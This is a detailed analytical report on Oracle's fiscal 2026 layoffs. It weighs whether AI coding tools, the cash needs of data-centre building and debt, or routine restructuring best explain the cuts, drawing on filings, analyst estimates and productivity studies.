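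The $260 billion covers lease payments over almost two decades, so adding it to the $55.7 billion Oracle spent in a single year would be a mistake. Spread evenly over the life of the leases, it comes to between $14 billion and $17 billion a year. Oracle paid about $3 billion on all its leases in fiscal 2026, so its annual rent would rise to several times that amount once the new sites open. Those payments will mostly reduce cash from operations, so they will lower free cash flow without appearing as capital expenditure.

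Oracle also had $13.3 billion of purchase commitments at the end of May, mainly for electricity at its data centres. After the fiscal year closed, it committed to buy another $19 billion of cloud equipment over five years.

Capital expenditure also excludes any chips that customers buy and supply for Oracle to run. In its June results, Oracle (2026) put the hardware that customers had prepaid or supplied under its large AI contracts at $75 billion. Oracle buys the prepaid hardware itself, so that part still counts as its capital expenditure. The $55.7 billion leaves out the supplied hardware and therefore understates the amount of equipment going into Oracle's data centres.

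### Spending in fiscal 2027

In the 10-K, Oracle says it expects capital expenditure to keep rising in fiscal 2027 and the years after, but it gives no figures. Hilary Maxson, the chief financial officer, gave them on a call with analysts on 10 June. According to MarketBeat's (2026) summary, she expected a "net cash outlay" of about $70 billion, after subtracting $20 billion to $25 billion for customer prepayments and timing effects. Reported capital expenditure would therefore be $90 billion to $95 billion.

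The Star describes the difference of up to $25 billion as money Oracle expects back from customers, but some of it is probably short-term credit that Oracle has to repay. Oracle's table for fiscal 2026 shows that $3.3 billion of the $7.9 billion the company deducted was short-term financing for equipment, and the other $4.6 billion came from customers.

| Billions of dollars | Fiscal 2026 | June to August 2026 | Fiscal 2027 (forecast in June) |
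|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | 55.7 | 28.5 | 90 to 95 |
| Customer prepayments | −4.6 | −11.4 | −20 to −25, including financing |
| Short-term financing | −3.3 | +0.8 | included above |
| Net cash outlay | 47.7 | 18.0 | about 70 |

The middle column, from the September results, has the latest figures. In three months Oracle spent more than half as much as in the whole of fiscal 2026, and more than three times as much as in the same quarter a year earlier. Four quarters at that rate would total $114 billion, well above the forecast. Because customers paid so much of the bill in advance, the net outlay would be $72 billion, close to what Maxson said. It is too early to say whether Oracle will overshoot again, since it may have bought a lot of equipment early in the year.

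The prepayments also made the quarter's free cash flow look better. It was minus $5.4 billion, and without them it would have been about minus $16.8 billion. Prepayments are real cash, but Oracle owes the customers computing power in return, so it can't count on collecting the same money again.

### Why the two sums are not like for like

Severance is a one-off cost, while the saving from cutting a job recurs each year. If Oracle pays $60,000 in severance to an employee who costs it $150,000 a year, it recovers the money within five months. After that it saves $150,000 a year, provided it doesn't hire a replacement or pay a contractor to do the same work. When Oracle launched the plan, it included expected cost savings in its forward-looking statements, and it has since reinvested some of those savings.

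Oracle pays most of the price of a data centre at the start and hopes to earn revenue from it for years afterwards, while also paying for power, rent and eventually new servers. Sales of cloud infrastructure rose by $7.9 billion in fiscal 2026, to $18.1 billion, which is some evidence that the spending is producing revenue. But the cost of running the cloud and software business rose by $6 billion, and that business's profit margin fell from 63% to 59%. Whether the new data centres are a good investment depends on how much capacity customers use and pay for over the next decade or so.

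Oracle also accounts for the two kinds of spending differently. Spending $60,000 on severance reduces that year's profit by the full amount, while spending it on a server that lasts six years reduces profit by only about $10,000 a year. In fiscal 2026, the restructuring charge reduced profit by $1.84 billion and depreciation reduced it by $7.6 billion, a ratio of about one to four. The ratio of the charge to the $55.7 billion of capital spending was about one to thirty.

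To judge whether the job cuts helped to pay for data centres, one would also have to set that ratio aside and compare the payroll Oracle saves each year with its annual cash shortfall. The restructuring charge is little help in estimating the payroll savings, because $60,000 of severance could go to a highly paid engineer with few years of service or to a lower-paid employee with many.

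## The view that AI took over the work

Cutting jobs saves money in the long run only if Oracle can manage without the people. Its executives say it can because AI now writes much of the company's software, which lets its programmers work in smaller teams. They told investors this three weeks before the largest round of layoffs.

### What the executives said

In its results of 10 March 2026, Oracle (2026) said AI models had become so efficient at writing code that it had been reorganising product development into smaller teams. It said the technology was helping it "build more software in less time with fewer people", and that building more applications for more industries at a lower cost was making its application business more profitable.

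This is much more specific than the sentence in the 10-K. Oracle named the group of employees affected and described a change it had already begun. It didn't say how many people had left those teams or how many more applications they had built.

According to CRN's *Oracle Q3 Earnings* (2026), co-chief executive Mike Sicilia told analysts the same day that smaller engineering teams were using AI coding tools to build new products, including a website generator that Oracle had used for its own site. He also said that AI coding "would be a threat if we weren't adopting" the tools. Investors were worried at the time that start-ups would use AI to write cheap rivals to established business software, a prospect they called the "SaaSpocalypse" (SaaS is software that customers rent over the internet). Larry Ellison said this threat applied to other companies. He thought Oracle's coding tools would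 let it build whole sets of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to automate health care and financial services.

Clay Magouyrk, the other co-chief executive, called OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude "incredible tools" while talking about the demand they create for Oracle's computing power, not about Oracle's own staff.

Shareholders feared that AI would hurt Oracle, so the executives had good reason to play up how much it was helping. Their claim about smaller teams was partly a sales pitch, though it could still be true. Ellison went further at a developers' conference that spring, saying that AI models, not Oracle, were writing Oracle's code.

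Oracle said less about this afterwards. In its June results, it credited part of its growth in adjusted operating profit to "operating efficiency actions" without explaining them, and it didn't repeat the claim about smaller teams. Ellison didn't speak on that quarter's call, which CRN's *Oracle Q4 Earnings* calls a rarity. In its September results, Oracle mentioned workforce restructurings only in a list of risks.

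Oracle told the BBC it was restructuring its development group to have "the right people" working on cloud and AI products, according to TechRepublic's *Oracle Cuts 21,000 Jobs as It Rebuilds Around AI*. A company could say that whether it needed fewer programmers or just wanted different ones.

### How AI could shrink a team

A coding agent is an AI program that can read a company's existing code, edit it, run tests and try again when they fail. Suppose a hospital wants a new kind of report from its Oracle records system. Without an agent, a programmer studies the old code, writes the change, tests it and asks a colleague to review it. With an agent, the programmer describes the change, then checks the code and tests that the agent drafts. Agents can also help move a program or a customer's data from an old system to a new one. This work, called migration, is slow and repetitive and can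 occupy large teams.

The number of people this saves depends on how much of the job was coding. For example, a team of ten might spend 40% of its time writing and testing code, equivalent to four people's full-time work. If an agent took over three quarters of that, it would save the work of three people. Checking the agent's code would take one person's time, so the net saving would be two people, and Oracle could maintain the same product with a team of eight.

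Database administrators install updates, make backups and find out why a database is slow. If software does the routine work and passes unusual problems to a person, one administrator can look after many more databases. Customer support can change in the same way, with a chatbot answering common questions and engineers taking the difficult ones. Sicilia said in March that Oracle had put more than 1,000 AI agents into its business applications. CRN noted that this count excludes the agents Oracle uses internally.

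Oracle has good evidence that it can run databases with few administrators. It sells Autonomous Database, which automates much of the maintenance. On Oracle's page about its own use of the product, one development director says a team operates about 5,000 databases without administrators, and another manager reports more than 13,500 without a dedicated administrator. These testimonials promote the product, but they describe Oracle's own operations. They don't show that anyone lost a job, since those teams may never have had administrators.

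This kind of automation is also older than the current coding tools. In 2018 Computer Weekly was already discussing what would happen to database experts if the autonomous database made basic maintenance unnecessary. The technology makes it more plausible that Oracle needs fewer administrators. But unless newer AI agents greatly extended what it could do, a technology this old is a poor explanation for a sudden fall in headcount in fiscal 2026.

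Even if AI reduces the number of people needed per product, total staff falls only if productivity grows faster than the amount of work Oracle wants done. If each product needs 20% fewer people and Oracle builds 25% more products, it needs as many people as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Oracle said in March that it was building more software, so some of the productivity gain probably went into that extra work.

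### Tasks, whole jobs and expected gains

In the imaginary team of ten, AI did part of everyone's job rather than the whole job of either person who left, and the remaining eight divided up the rest. The claim that AI replaced a whole job is stronger, because it requires a system that handles nearly everything an employee did, including the unusual cases. People usually have this kind of replacement in mind when they read that AI took someone's job.

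A company can also cut jobs because it expects AI to do the work later. Oracle seems to have made at least some of its cuts for this reason. Ford (2026) reported in *Oracle Plans Thousands of Job Cuts in Face of AI Cash Crunch*, published by Bloomberg in early March, that the cuts would target roles expected to diminish because of AI. If the tools turn out worse than management hoped, the remaining staff have to absorb the work, or it doesn't get done and the company eventually hires again.

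In its March statement, Oracle described gains from AI that it had already made, at least in product development. Some of the employees it dismissed gave a different account. A technical writer said Oracle had asked her team to document its workflows to train AI systems, but that the internal chatbots she had to use saved no time. A senior software manager said junior engineers used AI to produce faulty code, which senior engineers then spent their time fixing. Another former employee, from the old Cerner business, found AI helpful but said that Oracle raised its expectations even faster and that she ended up working 60 to 80 hours a week.

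Only a few people gave these accounts, and they had reason to be angry with Oracle. Still, the first two are what one would expect if Oracle cut jobs before the tools were ready. The third is consistent with AI taking over some tasks and staff working longer hours to do the rest.

CRN's *Oracle Layoffs Hit Sales, Engineering, Security* reports that those dismissed included a NetSuite account manager who handled 90 to 150 customer accounts through partner firms, and someone who ran a Microsoft partnership worth over $1 billion. AI might write some of their emails and reports, but a coding agent can't do their jobs. The March statement covered only product development, so attributing the sales cuts to AI would require other evidence.

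### The 47 database administrators

In the most specific story about AI replacing people at Oracle, automated systems supervised by three senior architects supposedly took over the work of a team of 47 database administrators in Austin, Texas. The Next Web repeated the story in June, credited it to Time magazine and warned that Oracle's disclosures didn't allow it to verify the account. It also wrote that Oracle had described replacing entire database teams with AI agents, but it quoted no such statement.

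The story is older than that article. The financial news site investingLive (2026) published the earliest traceable version on 12 March, before the mass dismissals. It attributed the story to unnamed people inside Oracle, produced no documents and didn't mention Time. It is unclear whether investingLive spoke to these people itself or picked the story up from an earlier post.

According to investingLive, Oracle had spent about eight months testing AI agents that maintained databases, improved their performance and checked backups. The site also reported that the agents could handle roughly 94% of database problems before a person had to step in. Cutting a team from 47 to three also removes 94% of its jobs. The match may be a coincidence, or someone may have derived one figure from the other.

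Several other claims in the article are wrong or doubtful. It described TD Cowen's estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 job cuts as publicly confirmed. It also said some employees would get up to 18 months' salary and early access to their shares, which is far more generous than the reported US terms. It tied much of the restructuring to automation in Oracle's cloud infrastructure business, but The Next Web later reported that cloud infrastructure teams were largely spared and that some had grown.

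These problems are a good reason not to treat the Austin story as established, however many websites repeat it. They don't disprove it, because a source can be wrong about severance and still know what happened to one team.

The story is also hard to judge because neither article makes clear whether the other 44 people lost their jobs or moved to other work, or whether the databases ran as well afterwards. Official notices may not show whether they were dismissed. The federal layoff law generally applies only when at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs, so 44 dismissals alone wouldn't trigger a notice.

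The story is plausible, given what Oracle says about its own databases, but nobody has confirmed it. If every detail were true, it would be an example of AI replacing whole jobs and would account for about 0.2% of the 21,000 job cuts.

### A company that doubled its programmers' output

Better evidence about programming comes from other companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied an unnamed, medium-sized business software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling engineers' output within a year using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product.

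The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends by looking at colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. The comparison included only the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months.

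Output per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose about 12% when they began using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. The changes didn't get smaller, as they would have if people had split up their work to hit the target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise.

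Not all of the doubling was due to AI. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%, after adjusting for whatever affected everyone in a given month. Two stricter methods give gains of about 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers reasonably think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but developers also chose when and how much to use AI. The size of the gain is therefore quite uncertain.

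The extra code also needed review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. A flat reversal rate is reassuring, but it may not reflect defects that nobody has noticed yet or code that will be hard to maintain in five years.

In further findings, developers who took up AI gained about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones the gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole reason. Oracle's database is decades old, and many of its other programs are also old. If the same pattern holds at Oracle, AI will help it much more with new cloud applications, which it was talking about in March, than with the old products that many of its programmers maintain.

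The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while output per developer roughly doubled, which suggests that about 50% more people were submitting code by the end. Some of the additional people may have been managers, whose output rose the most after they took up AI. Either way, the company used AI to produce far more code and doesn't seem to have used it to get by with fewer programmers.

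### More code, but not many more releases

A pull request is still only a step towards something a customer can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked work beyond that step for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The data combined public activity on the site with internal records from Microsoft, which owns it (Quartz, 2026). The researchers matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't, and compared how their work changed.

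The researchers measured commits, the individual changes a developer saves. Autocomplete tools, which suggest the next few lines, raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents, which work alongside the developer, brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents, which work alone for longer, brought it to 180%. But developers using AI started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, or finished versions, according to MIT Sloan.

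The gap is even wider for interactive agents alone. IT Brew reports increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases. The researchers also found a moderate rise in new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total use.

Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. People still have to decide what to build, check it and get it ready for customers, and faster coding doesn't by itself speed up that work. They estimate that the "elasticity of substitution" between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher values mean that AI can replace people more easily.

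A standard formula from economics gives a feel for how low 0.25 is. If AI and human effort matter equally, and each starts at 1, then:

1/output³ = ½ × 1/AI³ + ½ × 1/human³

If AI effort becomes unlimited while human effort stays at 1, the AI term disappears and output rises only to about 1.26. The equal weights are illustrative, and a slightly higher weight on AI would give the 30% gain that the researchers measured. With unlimited AI effort, a company could also keep its old level of output with about 21% less human effort.

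So a modest gain in finished software could still allow quite large job cuts. The next table shows how many programmers a company would need to keep its output the same, if each gain applied to every programmer and the measure reflected what customers want.

| Measured gain per developer | Programmers needed for the same output |
|---|---|
| 14% more pull requests (He and colleagues, a stricter method) | 88% |
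| 30% more releases (Demirer and colleagues) | 77% |
| 46% more pull requests (He and colleagues, main estimate) | 68% |
| 109% more pull requests (He and colleagues, total increase) | 48% |

Gains of this size are large enough to matter next to the 13% drop in Oracle's workforce, but only part of that workforce writes software. Neither study tested what happens when a company lays off programmers and tries to keep its output steady, and the people it lays off may be the ones who knew how to review the code. Releases are also an imperfect measure for Oracle, since companies can update cloud software continuously. Coding tools have improved since the studies' data ended, so the gains could be larger now.

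On balance, the two studies make Oracle's claim about smaller product teams believable, especially for new applications. They don't support extending it to sales, consulting or the rest of the company.

### The missing measurements

The main objection to the AI explanation is that Oracle has published no measure of the work AI does in the jobs it cut. JP Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Computer Weekly that when AI really replaces employees, the company already has a "vetted, proven and deployed" system that can do their work the day after they leave. This is a demanding standard, and Gownder thinks even big technology firms rarely meet it because their AI agents aren't mature enough to handle dozens of different kinds of job. Gownder thinks Oracle was more interested in raising its share price.

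Gownder's standard works well for whole jobs, and a story like the one from Austin should have to meet it. But it is too strict for a product team that goes from ten people to eight because AI speeds up everyone's coding. AI is the reason the team can manage without the two who left, even though no AI system does their work. Most of the plausible substitution at Oracle is of this kind, and it would be hard to see from outside the company.

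Oracle's defenders can reply that companies rarely publish such measures. The figures could help competitors, and managers often disagree about how to measure a programmer's output. The company that He and colleagues studied had detailed records of who used AI, what they produced and how much of that work it later reversed, but it shared them only on condition that the researchers didn't name it. Oracle's silence is therefore normal and isn't proof that AI did little.

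But the reply explains why the evidence is missing without supplying any, and Oracle had more reason than most companies to publish some. It sells AI agents and self-managing databases, so a documented case of its own support or finance department doing the same work with fewer people would be excellent advertising. Oracle advertises that it runs thousands of databases without administrators, but it hasn't said how many administrators it used to employ or how many it employs now.

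Hale (2026), in *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring*, reported that Oracle was still hiring for AI and data-centre roles during the September layoffs, so a smaller headcount does not mean that it needs fewer people everywhere. Some of the money it saved on other staff evidently went to employees in those roles, and much more was going into the data centres themselves.

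## The view that the cuts were made to pay for data centres

Oracle had a financial reason to cut jobs even if AI had taken over none of the work. Its data centre building programme cost far more than its operations brought in, its lenders were getting nervous, and payroll is one of the few large costs a company can reduce within months. Journalists and analysts gave this explanation for the coming cuts weeks before the dismissal emails went out.

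### The reports of a cash crunch

Ford tied the planned job cuts to Oracle's need to manage its cash during the data-centre expansion in the Bloomberg report of early March 2026. According to Stocktwits' summary of the report, *Oracle Reportedly Plans Thousands Of Layoffs Amid Growing AI Spend*, the cuts would go well beyond Oracle's usual rolling reductions. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans, who said the details could still change.

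The Week's *AI bill comes due* (2026) reports that Oracle had also told staff that week that it would review open job listings in its cloud division, which in effect slowed or froze hiring there. This fits the cash explanation. The cloud division was growing faster than any other part of Oracle, so it is unlikely to have run out of work. AI coding tools could have reduced its need for programmers, but companies also freeze hiring when they want to stop spending.

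Bloomberg gave cash as one reason for the cuts, but also reported that some of them targeted roles Oracle expected to need less because of AI. Many later accounts repeated only one of these reasons. On its March earnings call, Oracle neither confirmed nor denied that layoffs were coming (BenefitsPRO, 2026).

### AI as a worker and AI as an expense

People who blame AI for a job loss at Oracle may mean that software now does the work, or that Oracle wanted to spend the salary on chips. Either claim can be true without the other.

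If Oracle dismisses a salesperson, assigns no one else to the accounts and spends the money on servers for OpenAI, spending on AI has displaced spending on staff, but AI has not taken over the salesperson's work. AI has taken over work if a programming team needs two fewer people because it uses coding agents. If Oracle then pays the savings to shareholders as a dividend, those cuts have not funded data centres.

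Both explanations can also apply to the same job. A shortage of cash might determine how many people Oracle cuts and when, while AI tools influence which teams it thinks can cope with fewer staff. This is the most natural reading of Bloomberg's report.

If Oracle cut a job only to save cash, it may hire for that job again once the data centres cover their costs, but it has no reason to if AI now does the work.

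### TD Cowen's estimate

TD Cowen made the financial argument in late January, two months before the largest round of layoffs. It estimated that Oracle's contract with OpenAI could require $156 billion of capital spending and that job cuts could free up $8 billion to $10 billion of cash flow, according to Capacity (2026). It also suggested that Oracle might sell Cerner.

This was an outside analyst's scenario, not a leaked plan. Still, the bank expected very large cuts because of Oracle's finances, and they followed, which supports the cash explanation. That support is weaker because Oracle had started its restructuring plan the summer before, and anyone could see that more cuts were coming.

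TD Cowen's cash estimate of $8 billion to $10 billion looks too high. For 20,000 to 30,000 job cuts, it works out at roughly $333,000 to $400,000 per job. Oracle's operating expenses in fiscal 2026 were $46.8 billion, or $30.8 billion without depreciation, amortisation, restructuring and stock awards. The lower figure is about $203,000 per employee, using the average of the two year-end headcounts. The $30.8 billion also includes electricity, rent, advertising and contractors, so the average employee must cost Oracle less than $203,000 a year in cash.

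TD Cowen may have counted several years of savings, or costs other than pay. Otherwise, the people Oracle dismissed would have to have cost far more than the average employee, which is hard to reconcile with reports of heavy cuts in India.

Other analysts made the same argument without giving a figure. Constellation Research, a technology advisory firm, wrote that Oracle was "clearly choosing GPUs over people" (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that most AI systems run on). But it left open whether AI had made Oracle more efficient or the company had to save money wherever it could.

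### The debt

Oracle issued $43.0 billion of senior notes, a type of bond, in fiscal 2026. Its total borrowings rose from $92.9 billion to $130.1 billion. In February 2026 it also raised $5 billion from preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend of 6.5% a year and later converts into ordinary shares.

Interest expense rose 29% to $4.6 billion. It will keep rising, because Oracle sold more than half of the year's new notes in February and so paid interest on them for only part of the year. At their stated rates, the new notes will cost about $2.4 billion in interest over a full year.

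Borrowing was also getting more expensive. Oracle paid 6.10% on 40-year notes in September 2025 and 6.85% five months later. Changes in general interest rates could explain some of the increase, but it would still have been unwelcome to a company with so much left to borrow.

S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that the six largest builders of data centres, including Oracle, will spend more cash than they generate in 2026 and 2027. Oracle started with much more debt relative to its earnings than Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Its debt was about 4.3 times its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), while their ratios were all below 1, according to an analysis on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext. Those four companies can absorb several bad years more easily than Oracle can.

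### Why the credit rating matters

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Grades from AAA down to BBB- are "investment grade", and anything lower is "speculative", or junk. In December 2025, after Oracle's shares fell 11% on its quarterly results, principal financial officer Doug Kehring called keeping the investment-grade rating a "foundational principle" (Fortune, 2025). *Oracle is under pressure from more than $100 billion in debt* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Clay Magouyrk, the co-chief executive, told analysts Oracle would need to raise less than the $100 billion some of them expected. In February 2026, Oracle announced plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year.

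A lower credit rating would raise Oracle's interest bill. Oracle warns in the 10-K that a downgrade could also affect the terms or availability of data-centre leases, make it ineligible to contract with certain customers and force it to put up more collateral. Credit requirements are already a problem for Oracle in Wisconsin, where it sued the utility regulator over new rules for data-centre operators, Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service reported. Oracle therefore has good reason to show lenders that it controls its costs.

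The rating agency Moody's, which rates Oracle two steps above junk, lowered its outlook on the company to negative in 2025 because of the speed and scale of Oracle's investment, according to *Moody’s revises Oracle’s outlook to negative amid AI expansion*. On 9 July 2026, S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, one step above junk. It expected a cash shortfall of nearly $42 billion in fiscal 2027, up from an earlier forecast of $24 billion, PPC Land reported. S&P forecast that the shortfall would narrow to about $25 billion in fiscal 2028 and disappear by 2029, according to BondbloX.

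The downgrade suggests that the danger Oracle's executives talked about in December was real, and that cutting jobs was not enough to prevent it. The downgrade came after the layoffs, so it can't have caused them.

### Contracts that require building first

Oracle answers worried lenders by saying that customers have already signed up for the capacity. Its remaining performance obligations, the contracted revenue it has not yet recognised, rose from $138 billion to $638 billion during fiscal 2026. The $638 billion figure is nearly ten times the year's total revenue.

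Oracle expects to recognise about 12% of that, or $77 billion, within a year, 34% ($217 billion) in the two years after that, another 34% in the following two, and the rest later. Oracle can't speed this up much, because it earns cloud revenue only as it provides the service, which requires a working data centre equipped with chips.

In a hypothetical contract, a customer agrees to pay Oracle $2 billion a year for five years. Oracle spends $6 billion on servers before the service starts, then $0.6 billion a year on power and rent. That leaves $1.4 billion a year, so Oracle doesn't recover the $6 billion until the fifth year, and it ends up $1 billion ahead. If Oracle signs one such contract every year, it will spend more than it collects for the first five years even though every contract is profitable, and the shortfall will be larger if it grows faster.

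S&P seems to view Oracle's contracts similarly. On a call about the downgrade, it said Oracle should be collecting cash in years three, four and five (quoted in Koharki, 2026, *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*). Koharki, an accounting professor, thinks S&P is being generous, because S&P also called Oracle a "show me" story with limited visibility.

Until the new contracts pay off, the money for the new data centres has to come from lenders, shareholders, customer prepayments or Oracle's older businesses. Oracle collects most of its operating cash from cloud and software support customers, and it lists employee costs first among its main uses of that cash. Software support alone brought in $19.8 billion in fiscal 2026 and barely grew. If Oracle can run those older products with fewer people, it has more cash for the data centres.

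The value of the contracts also depends on whether the customers can pay. OpenAI accounts for roughly half of the $638 billion, mainly through a deal that Reuters puts at $300 billion. S&P called OpenAI a "key credit risk" because Oracle could be left with data centres it can't fill if OpenAI failed, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use more of any spare capacity themselves than Oracle could.

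No single customer made up 10% or more of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026. Its dependence on OpenAI is therefore almost entirely in the future, though Oracle is already borrowing and building. Oracle warns that its data-centre leases usually don't match the length of its customer contracts, so it may have to keep paying rent after a customer has left.

### How much the job cuts could save

Oracle doesn't publish what it saves by employing 21,000 fewer people. The table uses an assumed cash cost of $100,000 to $200,000 a year per job, including benefits and payroll taxes. The upper figure is probably too high, given the ceiling of about $203,000 calculated above and the lower salaries in India.

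| | At $100,000 per job | At $200,000 per job |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per year | $2.1 billion | $4.2 billion |
| As a share of fiscal 2026 capital expenditure | 4% | 8% |
| As a share of the fiscal 2026 free cash flow deficit | 9% | 18% |
| As a share of the deficit S&P forecasts for fiscal 2027 | 5% | 10% |
| As a share of fiscal 2026 interest expense | 46% | 91% |
| Time to recover the plan's $1.8 billion of restructuring costs | 10 months | 5 months |

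The calculation uses the net fall in headcount, not the number of layoffs, and assumes that the remaining staff cost the same as before. If Oracle hired contractors to replace some of the people who left, or paid much more for AI specialists, it saved less.

On these figures, the job cuts could not pay for the data centres. Even the higher saving would cover only about four weeks of capital spending in fiscal 2026.

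A better version of the argument is that the savings help Oracle borrow, because they recur every year, as interest payments do. At an interest rate of 6%, savings of $2.1 billion to $4.2 billion a year would cover the interest on $35 billion to $70 billion of debt. Oracle would still have to repay the principal, but most of the principal on its existing borrowings falls due after fiscal 2031, by which time it hopes the data centres will be earning a lot of money.

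The savings also look bigger on the measures lenders use. With debt unchanged, they would raise EBITDA enough to bring Oracle's ratio of debt to EBITDA down from 4.3 to between 3.8 and 4.0. S&P calculates the ratio differently, but it had set 4 as the level above which it might downgrade Oracle from BBB. The strongest form of the cash explanation is therefore that the savings could make a real difference to Oracle's credit rating, even though they are very small next to its capital expenditure.

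### Reasons to doubt that cash forced the cuts

Oracle wasn't about to run out of money. It ended May 2026 with $31.9 billion in cash and marketable securities, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. It also had an unused $10 billion credit line and permission to sell up to $20 billion of new shares, none of which it had sold. It had raised $30 billion from February's notes and preferred stock before it sent the dismissal emails on 31 March.

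But most of Oracle's $31.9 billion in cash was borrowed, and the company planned to spend it. At the $70 billion net outlay Oracle forecast for fiscal 2027, the cash would last less than six months. "Cash crunch" fairly describes what Oracle faced over the next few years, although it was not short of cash that spring.

The largest round of cuts cannot have saved Oracle much cash, if any, in fiscal 2026, because the company first had to cover notice pay and severance. If Oracle made those cuts to save money, it was looking to savings in fiscal 2027 and later.

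Oracle also had other ways to save. It paid $5.8 billion in dividends in fiscal 2026, more than the highest estimate of its payroll savings, and declared another quarterly dividend in June. It received $4.3 billion for its stake in the chip designer Ampere, about as much as that estimate. Oracle also says it can adjust the timing of some capital spending. So a shortage of cash doesn't by itself explain why Oracle chose to cut staff. Executives may have feared that a lower dividend or slower building would alarm investors more than layoffs would, or they may have thought they no longer needed the people.

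The 10-K gives some support to the view that Oracle cut jobs to pay for data centres, but Oracle doesn't state this as the reason. In a risk factor about data centres, it says that its commitments may require it to "reduce, delay or reprioritize other investments", but it doesn't mention staff there. Oracle reinvested some of the restructuring savings in cloud infrastructure, which doesn't establish that it made the cuts for that purpose.

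A need for cash can explain the cuts to sales staff and partnership managers better than AI can, because a coding agent can't do their jobs. The need for cash is much less help in explaining why Oracle cut one programmer rather than another.

### How investors reacted

If investors had thought the job cuts would repair Oracle's finances, its shares and bonds would probably have risen on the news. The evidence is too muddled to tell whether the shares did.

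Oracle's shares fell before the market opened one Monday in early February, as TD Cowen's scenario circulated, according to Stocktwits' *Oracle Analyst Warns Of 30,000 Layoffs, Asset Sale*. But on 2 February Oracle also arranged to sell up to $20 billion of new shares. This would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company, which alone could explain the fall.

Gerut wrote that by 9 March, four days after Bloomberg's report, Oracle's shares were down about 20% for the year. Much of that fall may have happened before the report. By the third week of June the shares were down only about 10%, so they had recovered about half the loss during the months that included the largest layoffs. The job cuts may not be the reason, because Oracle also published two sets of quarterly results in that time and its contracts grew.

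Oracle's shares fell about 5% to roughly $175 on 22 June, the day of its annual report. Invezz's *Oracle shares sink after annual filing reveals 13% workforce cuts* presents this as a reaction to the filing, but it isn't clear that Oracle had published the report before trading ended. Even if it had, investors had known about the layoffs for months, and the filing contained a lot of other news.

Oracle's share price after the July downgrade shows why one day's trading can be misleading. The shares rose 2.7% on the day S&P cut the company's credit rating, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026). A week later they fell nearly 6% as investors worried about the debt, according to Stanciuc's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (2026).

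The debt markets give clearer evidence, though it built up over months and not in response to any one announcement. By mid-July Oracle's ten-year bonds had yields closer to those of junk bonds than to those of investment-grade debt, Stanciuc wrote. Credit default swaps on Oracle's debt, which work like insurance against a failure to pay, also became more expensive. When Koharki wrote in September, the yearly cost of insuring the debt for five years had recently passed 2% of the amount insured. By 12 November it was around 3%, up from under 0.6% a year earlier, according to *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026). At that rate, insuring $10 million of debt would cost $300,000 a year. Dubitsky has long argued that Oracle will lose its investment-grade rating, but the market sets the price of the swaps.

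Lenders considered Oracle a much riskier borrower after the job cuts than before. They might have charged even more if Oracle had kept all its staff, but nobody can observe that alternative. The savings, however, were small compared with the growth in spending. S&P raised its forecast of Oracle's fiscal 2027 capital expenditure by about $35 billion, more than eight times the $4.2 billion that Oracle could save in a year under the highest pay assumption.

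## The view that this was another Oracle reorganisation

Oracle regularly cut jobs long before it had AI that could write its code or data centres it struggled to pay for. By the summer of 2025 it also had a large health business to absorb, older products with falling sales and a change of leadership on the way. On this view, most of the cuts in fiscal 2026 would have happened anyway.

### The earlier plans

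Oracle started restructuring plans in fiscal 2019, 2022 and 2024, and told investors to expect cost savings from the first two. At the end of February 2023, it still expected savings from the 2022 plan (Oracle, 2023). Three months later, it owed $199 million under that plan and other old plans, probably almost all of it for severance.

Oracle attributed the 2024 plan to "our acquisitions and certain other operational activities". It enlarged the plan in the second year and had nearly finished it by 31 May 2025, at a total cost of $746 million. Oracle began its next programme of cuts, the 2026 plan, within the following three months.

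The 2026 plan is much larger, but the money went to similar parts of the company. The table shows the two plans' costs in millions of dollars and each row's share of the total.

| | 2024 plan, fiscal 2024 and 2025 | 2026 plan, to 31 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and software | 304 (41%) | 659 (37%) |
| Hardware | 26 (3%) | 78 (4%) |
| Services | 82 (11%) | 307 (17%) |
| Other | 334 (45%) | 760 (42%) |
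| Total | 746 | 1,804 |

The share of severance in the "other" row, which probably includes most software developers, fell slightly. You would expect it to have risen if AI coding tools had been the main new cause, so this is decent evidence for the reorganisation view. But the rows are broad, and "other" also covers finance, legal and personnel staff, so the mix of people in it could have changed considerably even though the share stayed similar.

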